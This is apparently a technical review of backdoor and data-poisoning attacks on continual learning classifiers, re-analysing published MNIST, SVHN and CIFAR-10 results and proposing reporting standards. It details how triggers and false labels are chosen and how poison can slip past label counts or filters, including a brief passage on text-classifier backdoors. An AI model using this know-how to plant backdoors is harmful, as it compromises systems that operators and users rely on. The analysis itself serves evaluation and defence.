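On split MNIST, where the later tasks contain no 0, they gave triggered images of the second digit in each pair the label of the first. A 3 was labeled 2, a 5 was labeled 4, a 7 was labeled 6, and a 9 was labeled 8.

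The split rule changes the label from task to task and also gives the network weaker evidence about what the trigger means. In a permuted task, the 600 triggered images come from nine digits, about 67 from each, and all have the label 0. The square is the obvious feature they share. In the last split task, every triggered image is a 9 with the label 8. The network could learn that the square means 8 or that it swaps the two answers, and both rules fit the training data equally well because it contains no triggered 8s. The experimenter can distinguish the two by testing triggered images of both digits.

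### Which output unit learns the trigger

The table compares both rules under the three test conditions when an attacker poisons only the last of five tasks. It shows which output unit the poisoned images train the model to activate and whether the model could choose that unit for an image from task 1.

| Benchmark | Condition | Unit linked to the trigger | Available for a task 1 image? | Result if the model chooses it |
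|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | Task-incremental | 0 in the fifth head | No | Not applicable |
| Permuted MNIST | Domain-incremental | The shared 0 | Yes | Digits 1 to 9 become 0 |
| Permuted MNIST | Class-incremental | 0 under the fifth shuffle | Yes | Every answer is wrong, even for a 0 |
| Split MNIST | Task-incremental | 8 in the fifth head | No | Not applicable |
| Split MNIST | Domain-incremental | The shared "first digit" unit | Yes | A 1 becomes a 0 |
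| Split MNIST | Class-incremental | 8 | Yes | Both 0s and 1s become 8 |

The attacker has the most direct route in the domain-incremental condition, because the unit linked to the trigger also means 0 in task 1. This is true even for split MNIST, where the false labels change between tasks. *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* gives the possible outputs in this condition as 0 and 1 for every task, so relabelling 3 as 2, 5 as 4, 7 as 6 or 9 as 8 always changes the label from output 1 to output 0.

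In the class-incremental condition, the model can give a task 1 image a label from the current task, which is always wrong. If the attacker uses such a label as the false label, the trigger can cause an error on every task 1 image, including the 0s, so the attack can reduce task 1 accuracy to zero.

Class-incremental permuted MNIST also makes "class 0" ambiguous, because each permutation has its own 0. Rotated MNIST has the same problem. Umer and Polikar (2022) treated the digits of each rotation as ten new classes and named class 0 as the false label, without saying which of the five 0s they meant. Their accuracies don't show which, because the 0s of task 1 had no trigger, so the model could get those right and everything else wrong whichever 0 was the false label.

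In the task-incremental condition, the output unit linked to the trigger belongs to a different head from task 1's, so any damage to task 1 must come through the hidden layers. Van de Ven and Tolias keep the heads separate by applying the softmax, which turns output scores into probabilities, only to the units of the task in question.

### How a trigger could cross between separate heads

Suppose an image from task 1 produces the activity $h$ in the last hidden layer, a list of 400 numbers. Each output unit multiplies these by its own weights, adds them up and adds a constant. Let $u_0$ and $u_1$ be the weights of the units for 0 and 1, and let $c$ be the difference between their constants. The model answers 0 if

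$$(u_0-u_1)\cdot h + c > 0$$

and 1 otherwise. If the trigger changes the hidden activity by $\Delta$, the left-hand side changes by $(u_0-u_1)\cdot\Delta$. A triggered 1 with an original value of −6 becomes a 0 only if the trigger adds more than 6.

The poisoned images in task 5 train the network to make a different quantity large, namely

$$(u_8-u_9)\cdot\Delta$$

so that a triggered 9 becomes an 8. Nothing in the data for task 5 requires the same $\Delta$ to favour 0 over 1. It could push task 1 images towards 0, towards 1, or hardly at all, depending on how the weights of the two heads happen to line up. Even the word "first" in the labelling rule has no force here, since the first units of two separate heads have no weights in common.

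There is more reason to expect the attack to carry over in permuted MNIST with separate heads, because the fifth head and the first both have to recognise a 0, and the network may use similar hidden activity for a 0 in both tasks. A trigger that imitates this activity in task 5 might then also produce the answer 0 in task 1. It might not, because each head has its own weights and the network could represent a 0 differently for each.

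An experimenter can test whether the direction of the false labels matters by reversing it in half of the runs. On split MNIST, this would mean labelling triggered images of the first digit in each poisoned pair as the second, such as 8s as 9s. If the answers to triggered task 1 images move towards 0 under one rule and towards 1 under the other, the direction has carried over to task 1. If the errors look the same under both rules, the trigger is disturbing task 1 in some more general way.

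### The expectation of four false labels

Umer and colleagues expected their split MNIST rule to make the model give a triggered task 1 image "any one of the (four) false labels", meaning 2, 4, 6 or 8. This is reasonable in the class-incremental condition, where the model chooses among all ten digits. In the task-incremental condition, however, the model can only answer 0 or 1 for these images, so it can't give any of the four false labels.

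Umer and colleagues probably used the task-incremental condition for split MNIST, since their clean baseline is high. But their expectation makes sense in the condition where EWC would have forgotten task 1 before any attack.

The expectation still fails if all ten output units are trained together and the irrelevant ones are ignored at test time, because a task 1 image can still be labelled only 0 or 1. Triggered 9s would then lower the scores for both digits during task 5, but so would clean 8s and 9s, and neither kind of image is designed to favour 0 over 1.

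The attack on split MNIST may still have worked, since a change in the hidden layers can make the model confuse 0 with 1. But the model did not output the attacker's chosen label on task 1, so the result can show at most indirect damage there, caused by an association learned for other digits. Umer and colleagues report accuracies but not how often the model gave each answer. A table of answers for triggered 0s and 1s separately would have made the mismatch obvious.

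The same problem affects their explanation of why, on split MNIST, poisoning only the last task did slightly more damage than poisoning all four later tasks. They suggest that spreading the trigger over four labels weakened its link to each of them. With separate heads, the four labels don't compete for the same output, so the dilution would have to occur in the hidden layers, where a different $\Delta$ may work best for each head. That could happen, but the experiment did not measure it. A domain-incremental version would test the explanation, because all four labels reduce to one in that setting. If poisoning all four tasks still did less damage, the number of labels could not be the reason.

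EWC is unsuitable for this check because its domain-incremental baseline on split MNIST is too low. The test needs a different learner, such as one with generative replay. On permuted MNIST, EWC does well enough with a shared head for a direct test. But it does equally well there with separate heads, so the baseline of Umer and colleagues doesn't show whether their false label 0 was directly available for task 1.

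### Labels from outside the current task

An attacker might prefer a label from the target task, even though no clean image in the current task has it. Umer and Polikar (2022) tried this on class-incremental split MNIST. They inserted triggered images labeled 0 into the last task, which otherwise contained only 8s and 9s. The model's accuracy on task 1, tested with triggered 1s and clean 0s, was 43%, compared with 84% without the attack. This is close to the accuracy expected if the model classified every triggered 1 as a 0. The learner used generative replay, and the poisoned images came from task 1, so the attack differed from the 2020 one in more than the label.

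An outside label makes the attack more precise, because the attacker can make the model classify a 1 as a 0 instead of hoping for an 8. This may matter if some wrong answers are more useful to the attacker than others. The outside label also raises the accuracy floor, because the model is still correct when it gives the attacker's label to 0s in the target task.

Whether the learner can use a false label from another task depends on the experimental condition. In the class-incremental set-up of van de Ven and Tolias, the units for all classes seen so far remain active, so an image in task 5 labelled 0 can train the unit for 0. A label from a future task has no active unit yet, but an attacker can still use such a label if the experimenter creates all the units at the start.

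With separate heads, the fifth head has no unit for 0. A program written for the labels 8 and 9 should reject the image or report an error. If it renumbers the labels within each task, it may treat the 0 as the task's first digit, which is 8, and the experimenter will have run a different attack from the one intended. The attacker could use the label 0 only by also controlling the task number attached to each image. Submitting an image as part of task 1 would train the first head directly, but it would also add to the target task's training data after that task had ended, which the threat model excludes.

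In the domain-incremental condition, every task uses the same labels, so none comes from outside the target task. The attacker therefore gets the precision of a target-task label without adding anything unusual to the label set.

### How conspicuous the false labels are

A label from outside the task is very easy to detect if the operator knows which classes the task should contain. The last task of split MNIST should have no images labelled 0, so about 120 of them would stand out in a simple count, and deleting them would remove all the poison without losing any clean images. Counting labels would find every poisoned image even if a person would miss the trigger, as in the 2022 study, where the trigger was a frame around the edge of the image that raised black pixels from 0 to 0.03, on a scale where 1 is white.

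Umer and Polikar (2021) argue that replay hides such images because the learner already mixes imitations of old digits into each new task. This argument holds only if the operator checks the data after mixing. The generator produces its imitations inside the learner, but the poisoned images arrive with the new task's data, so an operator who checked the data on arrival would see 0s among the 8s and 9s. An outside label is harder to spot when old classes genuinely reappear in new data or when the boundaries between tasks are undeclared.

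False labels from within the task pass this check, but they still change the class sizes. On split MNIST, 120 extra images raise the number labelled 8 from about 6,000 to 6,120, so about 2% of that class is poisoned. On permuted MNIST, all 600 go into one of the ten classes, which raises the number labelled 0 from about 6,000 to 6,600 and makes about one in eleven of those labels false. An operator who sampled 50 of the images labelled 0 at random would draw four or five poisoned ones on average, compared with one in a sample of 50 from the 8s on split MNIST.

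A person can see that a 9 has been mislabelled as an 8, but a shuffled 3 looks like noise whatever its label. Software that compares images pixel by pixel doesn't have this difficulty. One simple filter averages all the images with a given label and discards those farthest from the average. Reordering the pixels of every image in the same way leaves these distances unchanged, so the filter should find mislabelled digits as easily in a permuted task as in the original images.

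Liu and Ditzler tested this filter on mislabelled 0s and 1s from rotated MNIST, with 1% of the last task poisoned. When the filter could discard 1% of the data, it caught 59% of the poisoned images. When it could discard 5%, it caught 98%, but it also discarded about four clean images for every poisoned one. On small colour photographs, it caught only 2% and 10% at the same two limits. When it compared the activity of a trained network's last hidden layer instead of raw pixels, it caught 33% and 58% of the mislabelled photographs.

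The MNIST figures probably overstate how well the filter would detect Umer and colleagues' poison. A 0 and a 1 are unusually easy to tell apart by their pixels, and easier than a 9 and an 8. Liu and Ditzler's poisoned images also came from task 1, so besides being mislabelled, they were rotated differently from the clean images around them. Umer and colleagues relabelled images from the current task, so their poisoned images differ from the clean ones around them only in the digit and a small square.

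## Measuring the damage: the 2020 backdoor experiment worked through

This section works through the 2020 experiment by Umer and colleagues because they published enough figures for a reader to check their conclusions. The figures point mostly to a backdoor, though Umer and colleagues call the result forgetting. The figures also don't support one of the comparisons between the attacks.

In their attacks on EWC, Umer and colleagues poisoned tasks 2 to 5 (sustained), tasks 4 and 5 (short-term) or task 5 alone (acute), at a rate of 1% each time. After the last task, they measured accuracy on task 1 with the trigger, a grey 3×3 square, on 0%, 10%, 25% and 50% of its test images. The test images of the other four tasks never had the square. The clean baseline, task 1 accuracy for EWC trained without poison, was 97.79% on permuted MNIST and 98.11% on split MNIST. The table shows task 1 accuracy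 after each attack, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Attack | No square | Square on 10% | Square on 25% | Square on 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted | Sustained | 97.97 | 91.96 | 83.32 | 68.64 |
| Permuted | Short-term | 98.04 | 96.49 | 94.29 | 90.43 |
| Permuted | Acute | 98.05 | 96.70 | 94.79 | 91.36 |
| Split | Sustained | 98.58 | 94.66 | 87.99 | 76.08 |
| Split | Short-term | 98.25 | 94.52 | 87.85 | 75.98 |
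| Split | Acute | 96.36 | 92.81 | 86.38 | 75.13 |

The paper has no error bars and does not state how many networks each figure represents, but the split MNIST accuracies for task 1 almost certainly each come from a single network. MNIST has 980 test images of the digit 0 and 1,135 of the digit 1, so task 1 has 2,115 test images. All thirteen of these accuracies, including the clean baseline, match a whole number of correct answers out of 2,115. For example, 1,609 correct answers give 76.08%, while 1,608 would give 76.03%. About one in five arbitrary percentages would match by chance, but all thirteen would be very unlikely to match if they were averages over several networks.

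The total of 2,115 also fits the columns with the square, so triggered images replaced clean ones in the test set. The calculations below rely on this.

### Forgetting or a backdoor

Accuracy on task 1 images without the trigger distinguishes forgetting from a backdoor. It is low if the network has forgotten the task, but may remain high if a backdoor causes errors only when the trigger is present.

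On permuted MNIST, accuracy on task 1 images without the trigger was slightly higher after each attack than with no attack. It was 97.97% after the sustained attack and 97.79% without one, a difference of 18 images in 10,000. The network could still perform task 1, since the images it misclassified with the square added were also in the untriggered test, where it classified 98% of all images correctly.

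This distinction affects how to repair the system. Retraining on clean task 1 images is a sensible response to forgetting, but those images contain no squares, so they give the network little training signal to change its response to one.

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) formally defines a successful backdoor using both kinds of accuracy. The poisoned model must do about as well as a clean model on clean inputs, and it must assign triggered inputs the attacker's label with comparably small error. All three attacks on permuted MNIST meet the first condition on task 1.

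The poison also slightly lowered accuracy on untriggered images of the fifth permuted task, from 96.26% to between 94.70% and 94.81%, a drop of about 1.5 points in each attack. Task 5 is the only task that all three attacks poisoned, so the false labels may have made it slightly harder to learn. Split MNIST shows no comparable drop on its fifth task.

Umer and colleagues also conclude that the attacker can control how much the model forgets by choosing how many test images to trigger. But the results for 10%, 25% and 50% come from the same trained network and differ only in the test set. Putting the square on more test images causes more errors, but it doesn't change how much of task 1 the network has forgotten.

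### Accuracy on the triggered images alone

Each reported accuracy with the square mixes triggered and untriggered images. If $p$ is the share of triggered images, $U$ the accuracy on untriggered images and $T$ the accuracy on triggered ones, the reported accuracy is

$$R = (1-p)\,U + p\,T$$

Umer and colleagues report $R$ and $U$ but not $T$, which is the figure that describes the backdoor. Solving for it gives

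$$T = \frac{R - (1-p)\,U}{p}$$

For the sustained attack on permuted MNIST with half of the images triggered, $T$ is 2 × 68.64 − 97.97, or 39.3%. The next table gives $T$ for every attack and value of $p$, in per cent. These values are calculated from the published figures and do not appear in the paper.

| Benchmark | Attack | T from the 10% test | T from the 25% test | T from the 50% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
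| Permuted | Sustained | 38 | 39 | 39 |
| Permuted | Short-term | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| Permuted | Acute | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Split | Sustained | 59 | 56 | 54 |
| Split | Short-term | 61 | 57 | 54 |
| Split | Acute | 61 | 56 | 54 |

The last column is the most reliable. The formula assumes that the untriggered images are as easy as the whole test set, and it multiplies any error in that assumption by $(1-p)/p$. This multiplier is 9 when a tenth of the images have the square and 1 when half do. An experimenter can avoid the problem by triggering every test image and reporting $T$ directly.

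On permuted MNIST, the three columns agree closely. The network got only 39% of triggered images right with the sustained attack, compared with 85% with the acute attack, where the square made little difference to most images. For permuted MNIST, the abstract's claim that poisoning 1% of a single task can compromise a network's memory rests on the acute attack's much weaker effect.

The damage also did not grow evenly with the amount of poison. Increasing the number of poisoned images from 600 to 1,200 lowered $T$ by about two points, and increasing it from 1,200 to 2,400 lowered $T$ by 44. The experiment used only one network per attack, so it is unclear whether this jump is typical.

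### From accuracy to attack success rate

Even $T$ doesn't show whether the attacker got the intended answer. For that, the usual measure is the attack success rate:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered images from other classes that get the attacker's label}}{\text{all triggered images from other classes}}$$

The denominator of the success rate excludes images that belong to the attacker's class, because the network is correct when it labels a triggered 0 as 0. *DeBackdoor* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors, distinguishes attacks that send every class to one label from attacks that send one particular class to another. On permuted MNIST, the attacker wants the network to label triggered digits from 1 to 9 as 0. On task 1 of split MNIST, the nearest equivalent is to make the network label triggered 1s as 0, so the success rate there is the share of triggered 1s that receive that label.

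The published accuracies set an upper limit on the success rate for permuted MNIST. In the sustained attack, the network got 60.7% of triggered images wrong. If the square was on all ten digits in their usual proportions, 90.2% of the triggered images were digits other than 0, so the success rate was at most 60.7/90.2, or 67%. The same calculation gives at most 19% for the short-term attack and 17% for the acute one. If the square was only on the digits 1 to 9, the limits are 61%, 17% and 15%.

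The true rates may be lower, because about 2% of images are misclassified without any square, and the network may have given some triggered images a wrong label other than 0. Umer and colleagues don't report which wrong labels it gave.

### How close the permuted MNIST result comes to the floor

The lowest accuracy the attack can cause depends on which test images have the square trigger. If all ten digits have it and the network classifies every image as 0, accuracy is 9.8%, because 980 of MNIST's 10,000 test images are zeros. If only the digits 1 to 9 have it, accuracy on the triggered images can fall to 0%. The sustained attack left accuracy at 39%, far above both minimums.

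A later experiment did reduce accuracy to about the minimum its test allowed. In 2022, Umer and Polikar poisoned only the last of five rotated MNIST tasks, again at a rate of 1% and with the false label 0, and put the trigger on every task 1 test image except the 0s. EWC's average accuracy on task 1 over ten runs fell from 88% to 10%. The clean 0s made up 9.8% of the test set, so the model must have misclassified nearly every triggered image. The acute attack on permuted MNIST also poisoned 1% of the last task, but the model still classified 85% of triggered images correctly.

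Several differences could explain this. Rotation, unlike shuffling, keeps the shapes of the digits. The faint frame used as the trigger in 2022 covers 460 of the 784 pixels, while the square covers nine. The output units probably differed too. The 2022 experiment used a shared head, while Umer and Polikar describe the 2020 study as task-incremental, which they define as always giving the model the task identity.

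If that description covers permuted MNIST as well as split MNIST, separate heads could explain why the acute attack was so weak. The sustained attack would need another explanation, perhaps that a trigger that has to produce a 0 in four heads comes to work through hidden activity that also signals a 0 in the first head.

Umer and colleagues did not put the square on test images from task 5, so it is unclear how well the network had learned the trigger there. If the network had labeled nearly all of those images as 0, the weakness would have been in carrying the backdoor over to task 1. If it had often labeled them as something else, that would have shown that it never learned a strong backdoor.

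Results from ordinary training suggest that such a square is easy to learn. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) poisoned 5% of the training images in unshuffled MNIST by adding a white 3×3 square in the same corner and labelling them 0. Even logistic regression, a linear classifier, then classified 98.6% of test images with the square as 0. The higher share of poisoned images and the brighter square may have helped, so the result doesn't establish that the 2020 network could learn its square as easily.

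### Three readings of 54% on split MNIST

On split MNIST, all three attacks left accuracy on triggered images at about 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. How close this is to total success depends on which answer the trigger produces, because task 1 has more 1s than 0s. If every image has the square, a network that always answers 0 gets 980 of 2,115 right, or 46.3%, while one that always answers 1 gets 53.7% right.

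The measured 54% is almost exactly what a network would score by always answering 1. That answer goes against the direction of the labelling rule, but the direction need not carry over between separate heads, so the network could still be answering 1 every time.

Other possibilities remain because Umer and colleagues don't state which digits had the square. The table gives three ways to arrive at 54%, ignoring the few errors the network makes without a trigger.

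| Test images with the square | What the network does with them | Triggered 1s that it calls 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0s and 1s | Always answers 1 | 0% |
| Both 0s and 1s | Gets the 0s right and most of the 1s wrong | about 86% |
| Only 1s | Gets just over half of them right | about 46% |

The same published accuracy is therefore consistent with a success rate of zero, about half or nearly nine in ten. Only a count of the network's answers for each digit can show which is correct.

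In all three attacks, the calculated accuracy on triggered images falls from about 60% when a tenth of the test images have the square to 54% when half of them do. A tenth of the test set is 211 images, and the proportion of 1s in a random sample of that size typically varies by about three points. A six-point gap could be chance in one attack, but its appearance in all three suggests that Umer and colleagues put the square on the same images each time and that this group had an unusual mix of digits.

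Under the first reading, the network always answers 1, so its accuracy equals the share of 1s among the triggered images, and about 60% of that tenth should be 1s. Under the second, it gets the 0s right and 86% of the 1s wrong, so only about 46% should be 1s. MNIST's test images come in a fixed order, so if the code took the first tenth of them, anyone with the files could count the digits and see which reading fits. Under the third reading, every triggered image is a 1, so the drift would need some other cause.

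### Was the acute attack worse on split MNIST?

When half of the test images carried the trigger, task 1 accuracy was 75.13% under the acute attack and 76.08% under the sustained attack. Umer and colleagues did not think statistical error explained the difference. They thought the sustained attack's use of four false labels had weakened the square's link to each label.

Contrary to that explanation, the acute attack did slightly less harm to the triggered images than the sustained one. Accuracy on those images was 53.9% after the acute attack and 53.6% after the sustained one, a difference of about three images. The gap in the reported figures comes from the untriggered images, where accuracy was 96.36% after the acute attack and 98.58% after the sustained one. Because these images are half the test set, that 2.22-point difference contributes 1.11 points to the gap, slightly more than the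 0.95 points to be explained.

The other columns confirm this. The acute network's disadvantage relative to the other attack shrinks as more test images get the square, from 2.22 points with no triggered images to 1.85 with 10%, 1.61 with 25% and 0.95 with 50%. A stronger link between the square and its label should widen the gap.

The acute network made 37 more errors than the clean baseline on ordinary task 1 images, a gap of 2.2 points and the only sign in the results of real forgetting on task 1. The poison may have caused it, but two networks trained with different random seeds can easily differ by this much. Van de Ven and Tolias, whose EWC code Umer and colleagues used, trained EWC on task-incremental split MNIST with 20 seeds and averaged 98.64% accuracy, with a standard error of 0.22. This implies a standard deviation of about one point between runs (0.22 × √20). The difference between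 two runs would then have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and probably more for a single task than for the five-task average they measured.

### The missing control

Training data can be clean or poisoned, and test images can be shown with or without the trigger, a grey square. Umer and colleagues report three of the four combinations. They never tested a network trained only on clean data on images with the square, so their results can't separate the effect of the poison from the effect of the square. The corner pixels of an ordinary MNIST image are almost always black, so a grey square there is a strange input for any network.

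Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, showed with text classifiers how misleading the omission can be. They ran triggered sentences through both poisoned and clean models. With a simple inserted trigger, the success rate was 100% on the poisoned models and between 8% and 9% on the clean ones, so the poison accounted for nearly all of the effect. Other attacks rewrite the sentence in a particular style, such as that of song lyrics, and use the style as the trigger. In one test on hate speech, the lyrics style had a success rate of 90.9% on a poisoned model and 90.8% on a clean one, so the poison contributed almost nothing.

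Shen and colleagues traced part of this to rewritten sentences that were unlike the training data, and part to rewrites that changed a sentence's meaning so that the attacker's label became correct. Only the first problem arises on MNIST, because adding a small square can't turn a 1 into a 0.

They propose reporting the difference between the success rates of the poisoned and the clean model. The same subtraction works for accuracy. If $C$ is the clean network's accuracy on ordinary task 1 images and $T_C$ its accuracy on triggered ones, the part of the trigger's effect that comes from the poison is

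$$(U - T) - (C - T_C)$$

The first bracket is the loss the square causes in the poisoned network, and the second is the loss it causes in the clean network. The difference $C - U$ measures forgetting and needs no triggered images. In the sustained attack on permuted MNIST, forgetting is −0.2 points and the first bracket is 58.7 points. The second bracket is unknown because $T_C$ is missing.

The control would probably not change the overall conclusion about the sustained attack. The acute attack used the same square, but accuracy on triggered images was 45 points higher than under the sustained attack, so the square alone is unlikely to explain most of the sustained attack's effect. The acute attack's effect is only 13 points, and the square might explain all of it.

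The split MNIST result is more doubtful, because accuracy on triggered images was the same whether the attacker had added about 120, 240 or 480 poisoned images. The attack may have reached its full effect with 120 images, or the square may confuse the network even without poisoning. Testing the clean network on triggered images would show which explanation is right and requires no further training.

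### What to report

*BackdoorBench* (2024) provides a standardised set of backdoor attacks and defences. It was a response to studies whose different settings had led to unfair comparisons and unreliable conclusions. Reporting a short list of results would prevent the problems above in a test on permuted or split MNIST.

- Accuracy on untriggered images of every task, for the poisoned learner and for the clean baseline. An average over tasks is not enough. In the sustained attack on permuted MNIST, triggering half of the task 1 images lowered task 1 accuracy by 29 points but the five-task average by only six.

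- The attack success rate for each true class, with the trigger on all test images of that class. The simplest form is a table of the network's answers to triggered images, with one row for each true digit. Adding the same table for the last poisoned task shows whether the network learned the trigger where the attacker planted it. Khan and Abusaqer give clean accuracy and success rate side by side and count success only on images from other classes, although they used a single seed.

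- The accuracy floor, calculated from the number of test images in each class, with a statement of which classes had the trigger. Accuracy below the floor does not mean a stronger backdoor. On Split-CIFAR10, Umer and Polikar attacked two replay learners and put the trigger on only one of task 1's two classes. Task 1 accuracy fell to 40% for one learner and 34% for the other, both below the 50% floor, while the success rates were 99% and 100%. Nearly all of the six-point difference came from clean images of the other class, which the second learner misclassified more often.

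- The number of random seeds and the spread of the results. With a standard deviation of one point, comparing two sets of ten independent runs gives a standard error of about 0.45 points. A gap of 0.95 points, like the one between the acute and sustained attacks, would then be just over two standard errors. Between two single runs, it says almost nothing.

- The same triggered images tested on an unpoisoned learner, for each seed. On permuted MNIST, this learner should have trained on the same pixel shuffles as the poisoned one, because a shuffle determines what the corner pixels represent in later tasks and so how the network responds to a square there.

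## Testing learners that replay old data

EWC does not train on a task's images after that task has ended. A learner with replay keeps training on earlier tasks, using either stored images or a generator's imitations of them. This can work against an attacker, because every later round of training repeats the correct labels for the target task. It can also help the attacker if poisoned images get into the replayed material.

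### How replay corrects or repeats a false label

Umer and Polikar attacked deep generative replay, which weights new images and imitations by the number of tasks so far. During task $t$, the classifier minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{t}\,L_{\text{new}} + \left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right)L_{\text{replay}}$$

In task 5, the new images therefore have a fifth of the total weight and the imitations have the rest. If the attacker adds poisoned images equal to 1% of the new data, those images have about 0.2% of the total weight. If the generator covers the four old tasks equally, imitations of task 1 have about 20%, roughly a hundred times as much as the poisoned images.

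Umer and Polikar call this a "built-in, natural defense" against an attacker who doesn't know about the replay. The defence should be weaker against a backdoor than against ordinary mislabelling, because the network can learn from an imitation of a plain 1 that a plain 1 is a 1 and still learn that a 1 with the trigger is a 0. Umer and Polikar adapted their attack to replay in both studies and reported no results for the unadapted version, so the strength of this defence is unknown.

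If another task follows the poisoned one, the generator may also imitate the poisoned images. In deep generative replay, the classifier saved at the end of the previous task labels each imitation. If the generator reproduces the trigger, that classifier assigns the false label and the learner trains on the backdoor again. If the generator loses the trigger, the image looks like an ordinary digit and the classifier will usually label it correctly. With a conditional generator, the learner picks a label first and the generator produces an image for it, so a false label can survive even if the generator loses the trigger.

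Stored images preserve both the trigger and the false label exactly. Ariffin et al. tested attacks on stored data in an intrusion detection system that learned to recognise new kinds of network attack in four stages. With a replay budget of 1%, flipping the stored labels reduced accuracy from 99.95% to 0.53%. A network trained without replay scored 0.52%, so the attack removed the buffer's whole benefit. A backdoor triggered by the timing of network packets left overall accuracy above 97%, while 95% to 100% of triggered connections received the attacker's label. The 1% appears to be the size of the buffer, not the share of it that was poisoned, so it isn't comparable with a 1% poisoning budget on MNIST. An attacker who can edit the buffer also has more power than one who only supplies new data.

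### The faint-frame attacks on MNIST

Umer and Polikar attacked two versions of deep generative replay. The plain version gives each imitation the single most likely label, while the version with distillation uses the previous classifier's probabilities for all classes. Their trigger was the faint border frame, which simple preprocessing could remove. They tested the attacks on split MNIST and rotated MNIST (up to 60 degrees).

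In 2021 they poisoned tasks 2 to 5, and in 2022 only task 5. At test time, they put the frame on every task 1 image except the 0s, so the accuracy floor is the share of 0s in the test set. The table gives task 1 accuracy in per cent, with the attack figures averaged over ten runs.

| Benchmark and condition | Replay learner | Clean baseline | Tasks 2–5 poisoned | Task 5 poisoned | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
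| Rotated, domain-incremental | Plain | 95.5 | 11.6 | 11 | 9.8 |
| Rotated, domain-incremental | Distillation | 96.8 | 10.5 | 11 | 9.8 |
| Split, domain-incremental | Plain | 96.1 | 44.9 | 46 | 46.3 |
| Split, domain-incremental | Distillation | 98.6 | 45.4 | 45 | 46.3 |
| Rotated, class-incremental | Plain | 72.9 | 8.9 | 8 | 9.8 |
| Rotated, class-incremental | Distillation | 80.2 | 8.8 | 10 | 9.8 |
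| Split, class-incremental | Plain | 84.1 | 42.0 | 43 | 46.3 |
| Split, class-incremental | Distillation | 95.0 | 43.0 | 44 | 46.3 |

Every attack reduced accuracy to about the floor. The result is clearest in domain-incremental split MNIST, where the model has only two possible answers, so any 1 it misclassifies must have received the attacker's label. Some results are slightly below the floor because the model also misclassified a few plain 0s. In the other three conditions, the model could have given a wrong label other than 0, and accuracy alone doesn't show how often it did.

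Poisoning one task did as much damage as poisoning four, but both attacks had already reduced accuracy to its floor, so the test could not have shown whether poisoning more tasks does more damage. Reducing the poisoning budget until the weaker attack does only partial damage would make it possible to compare them.

Neither experiment shows whether the generator passes the backdoor on to later tasks. In the 2022 experiment, the learner never replayed anything the generator had learned from the poisoned task. In the 2021 experiment, the generator could have passed on poison from tasks 2 to 4, but the attacker also added poison directly to every later task. Poisoning only task 2 would separate the generator's effect from that of the directly added poison.

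### Poison drawn from the target task

Umer and Polikar attacked EWC and synaptic intelligence by adding the frame to images from the current task. To attack replay, they took images from task 1, added the frame and a false label, and placed them in the training data of later tasks. In the 2021 version, the attacker prepares one set of these images, equal in number to 1% of task 1's images, and adds it to each later task.

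The poisoned images were themselves task 1 images, which weakens the claim that an attacker can damage a task through unrelated data. Nobody altered task 1's own training set, however, and the poison arrived with other tasks. In their 2022 paper, Umer and Polikar dismiss poisoning the target task's own data as an ordinary backdoor attack, but their attack on replay also trained the network on the same kind of images used in the test. On split MNIST, the network trained on framed 1s labelled 0 and was then tested on framed 1s.

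The remaining difference from an ordinary backdoor is the timing. The network had already learned task 1 when the poison arrived, and it was still rehearsing that task. The attack succeeded anyway, but that doesn't show that framed 8s and 9s would have had the same effect.

Target-task images also make an attack more direct when there is no trigger. Liu and Ditzler point out that a network's error on the target task rises as it reduces its loss on mislabelled images from that task. With a trigger, the same effect applies to target images that carry the trigger, and the network doesn't have to transfer the association between the trigger and the wrong label from other digits.

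The attacker must still have task 1 images when the later task begins. That is easy if the images are public, as with MNIST, but could be difficult if they are private. The images may also stand out in the later task's data. On domain-incremental split MNIST, counting labels would reveal nothing unusual, but anyone looking at the last task's images would see 1s among the 8s and 9s. On rotated MNIST, the poisoned digits would be upright while the others were rotated.

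The change of attack also prevents a fair comparison between learners. On rotated MNIST, EWC and generative replay both ended at about 10% accuracy on task 1, but the attacker used current-task images against EWC and target-task images against replay. The results therefore can't show that replay offers no protection. An experimenter could settle this by testing both learners against both kinds of poison on domain-incremental rotated MNIST, where both do well without an attack.

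### House numbers and colour photographs

Umer and Polikar repeated the 2022 attack on two harder datasets, split CIFAR-10 and split SVHN, the second of which uses photographs of house numbers from Google Street View. They again used five pairs of classes and poisoned only the last task. To keep the frame invisible in colour images, they blended it in at a weight of 0.01. The table gives task 1 accuracy and attack success rate, in per cent, in the domain-incremental condition.

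| Benchmark | Replay learner | Clean baseline | After attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split SVHN | Plain | 63 | 14 | 98 |
| Split SVHN | Distillation | 55 | 15 | 100 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | Plain | 81 | 40 | 99 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | Distillation | 80 | 34 | 100 |

The success rates are consistent with the near-total success on split MNIST, but the clean baselines are much weaker. SVHN's standard test set has 5,099 images of the digit 1 and 1,744 of the digit 0. If Umer and Polikar used all of them, a model that always predicted 1 would score 74.5% on task 1, better than either clean learner. The accuracy floor would be about 25%, and the results of 14% and 15% would mean that the attacked learners also misclassified about half of the plain 0s.

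A weak learner gives some triggered images the attacker's label by mistake, so the success rate overstates the effect of the poison. Each learner's baseline accuracy limits how large this error can be. With 63% accuracy on SVHN, the plain learner could have mislabelled at most half of the ordinary 1s as 0s before any attack, so the rate rose by at least 48 points. For the learner with distillation, it rose by at least 40 points. On CIFAR-10, where the two classes are equally common, the same calculation gives a rise of at least 60 points for both learners. These estimates assume that the frame alone does not add to a clean model's errors, which the published experiments don't test.

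The attack therefore does not seem to be specific to MNIST, at least when the poison comes from the target task and all tasks share two labels. Umer and Polikar did not attack the class-incremental versions of SVHN and CIFAR-10, because generative replay fails there even without an attack, so their class-incremental results come only from MNIST.

### Poisoning the generator to cause forgetting

The frame attacks work only if the attacker can alter test images. Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, designed an attack that makes the learner fail on ordinary images from old tasks. Their learner trains a separate conditional generator on each task's data, and the attacker poisons that data while the task is in progress. The attacker therefore poisons the target task's own training data, which Umer and Polikar ruled out.

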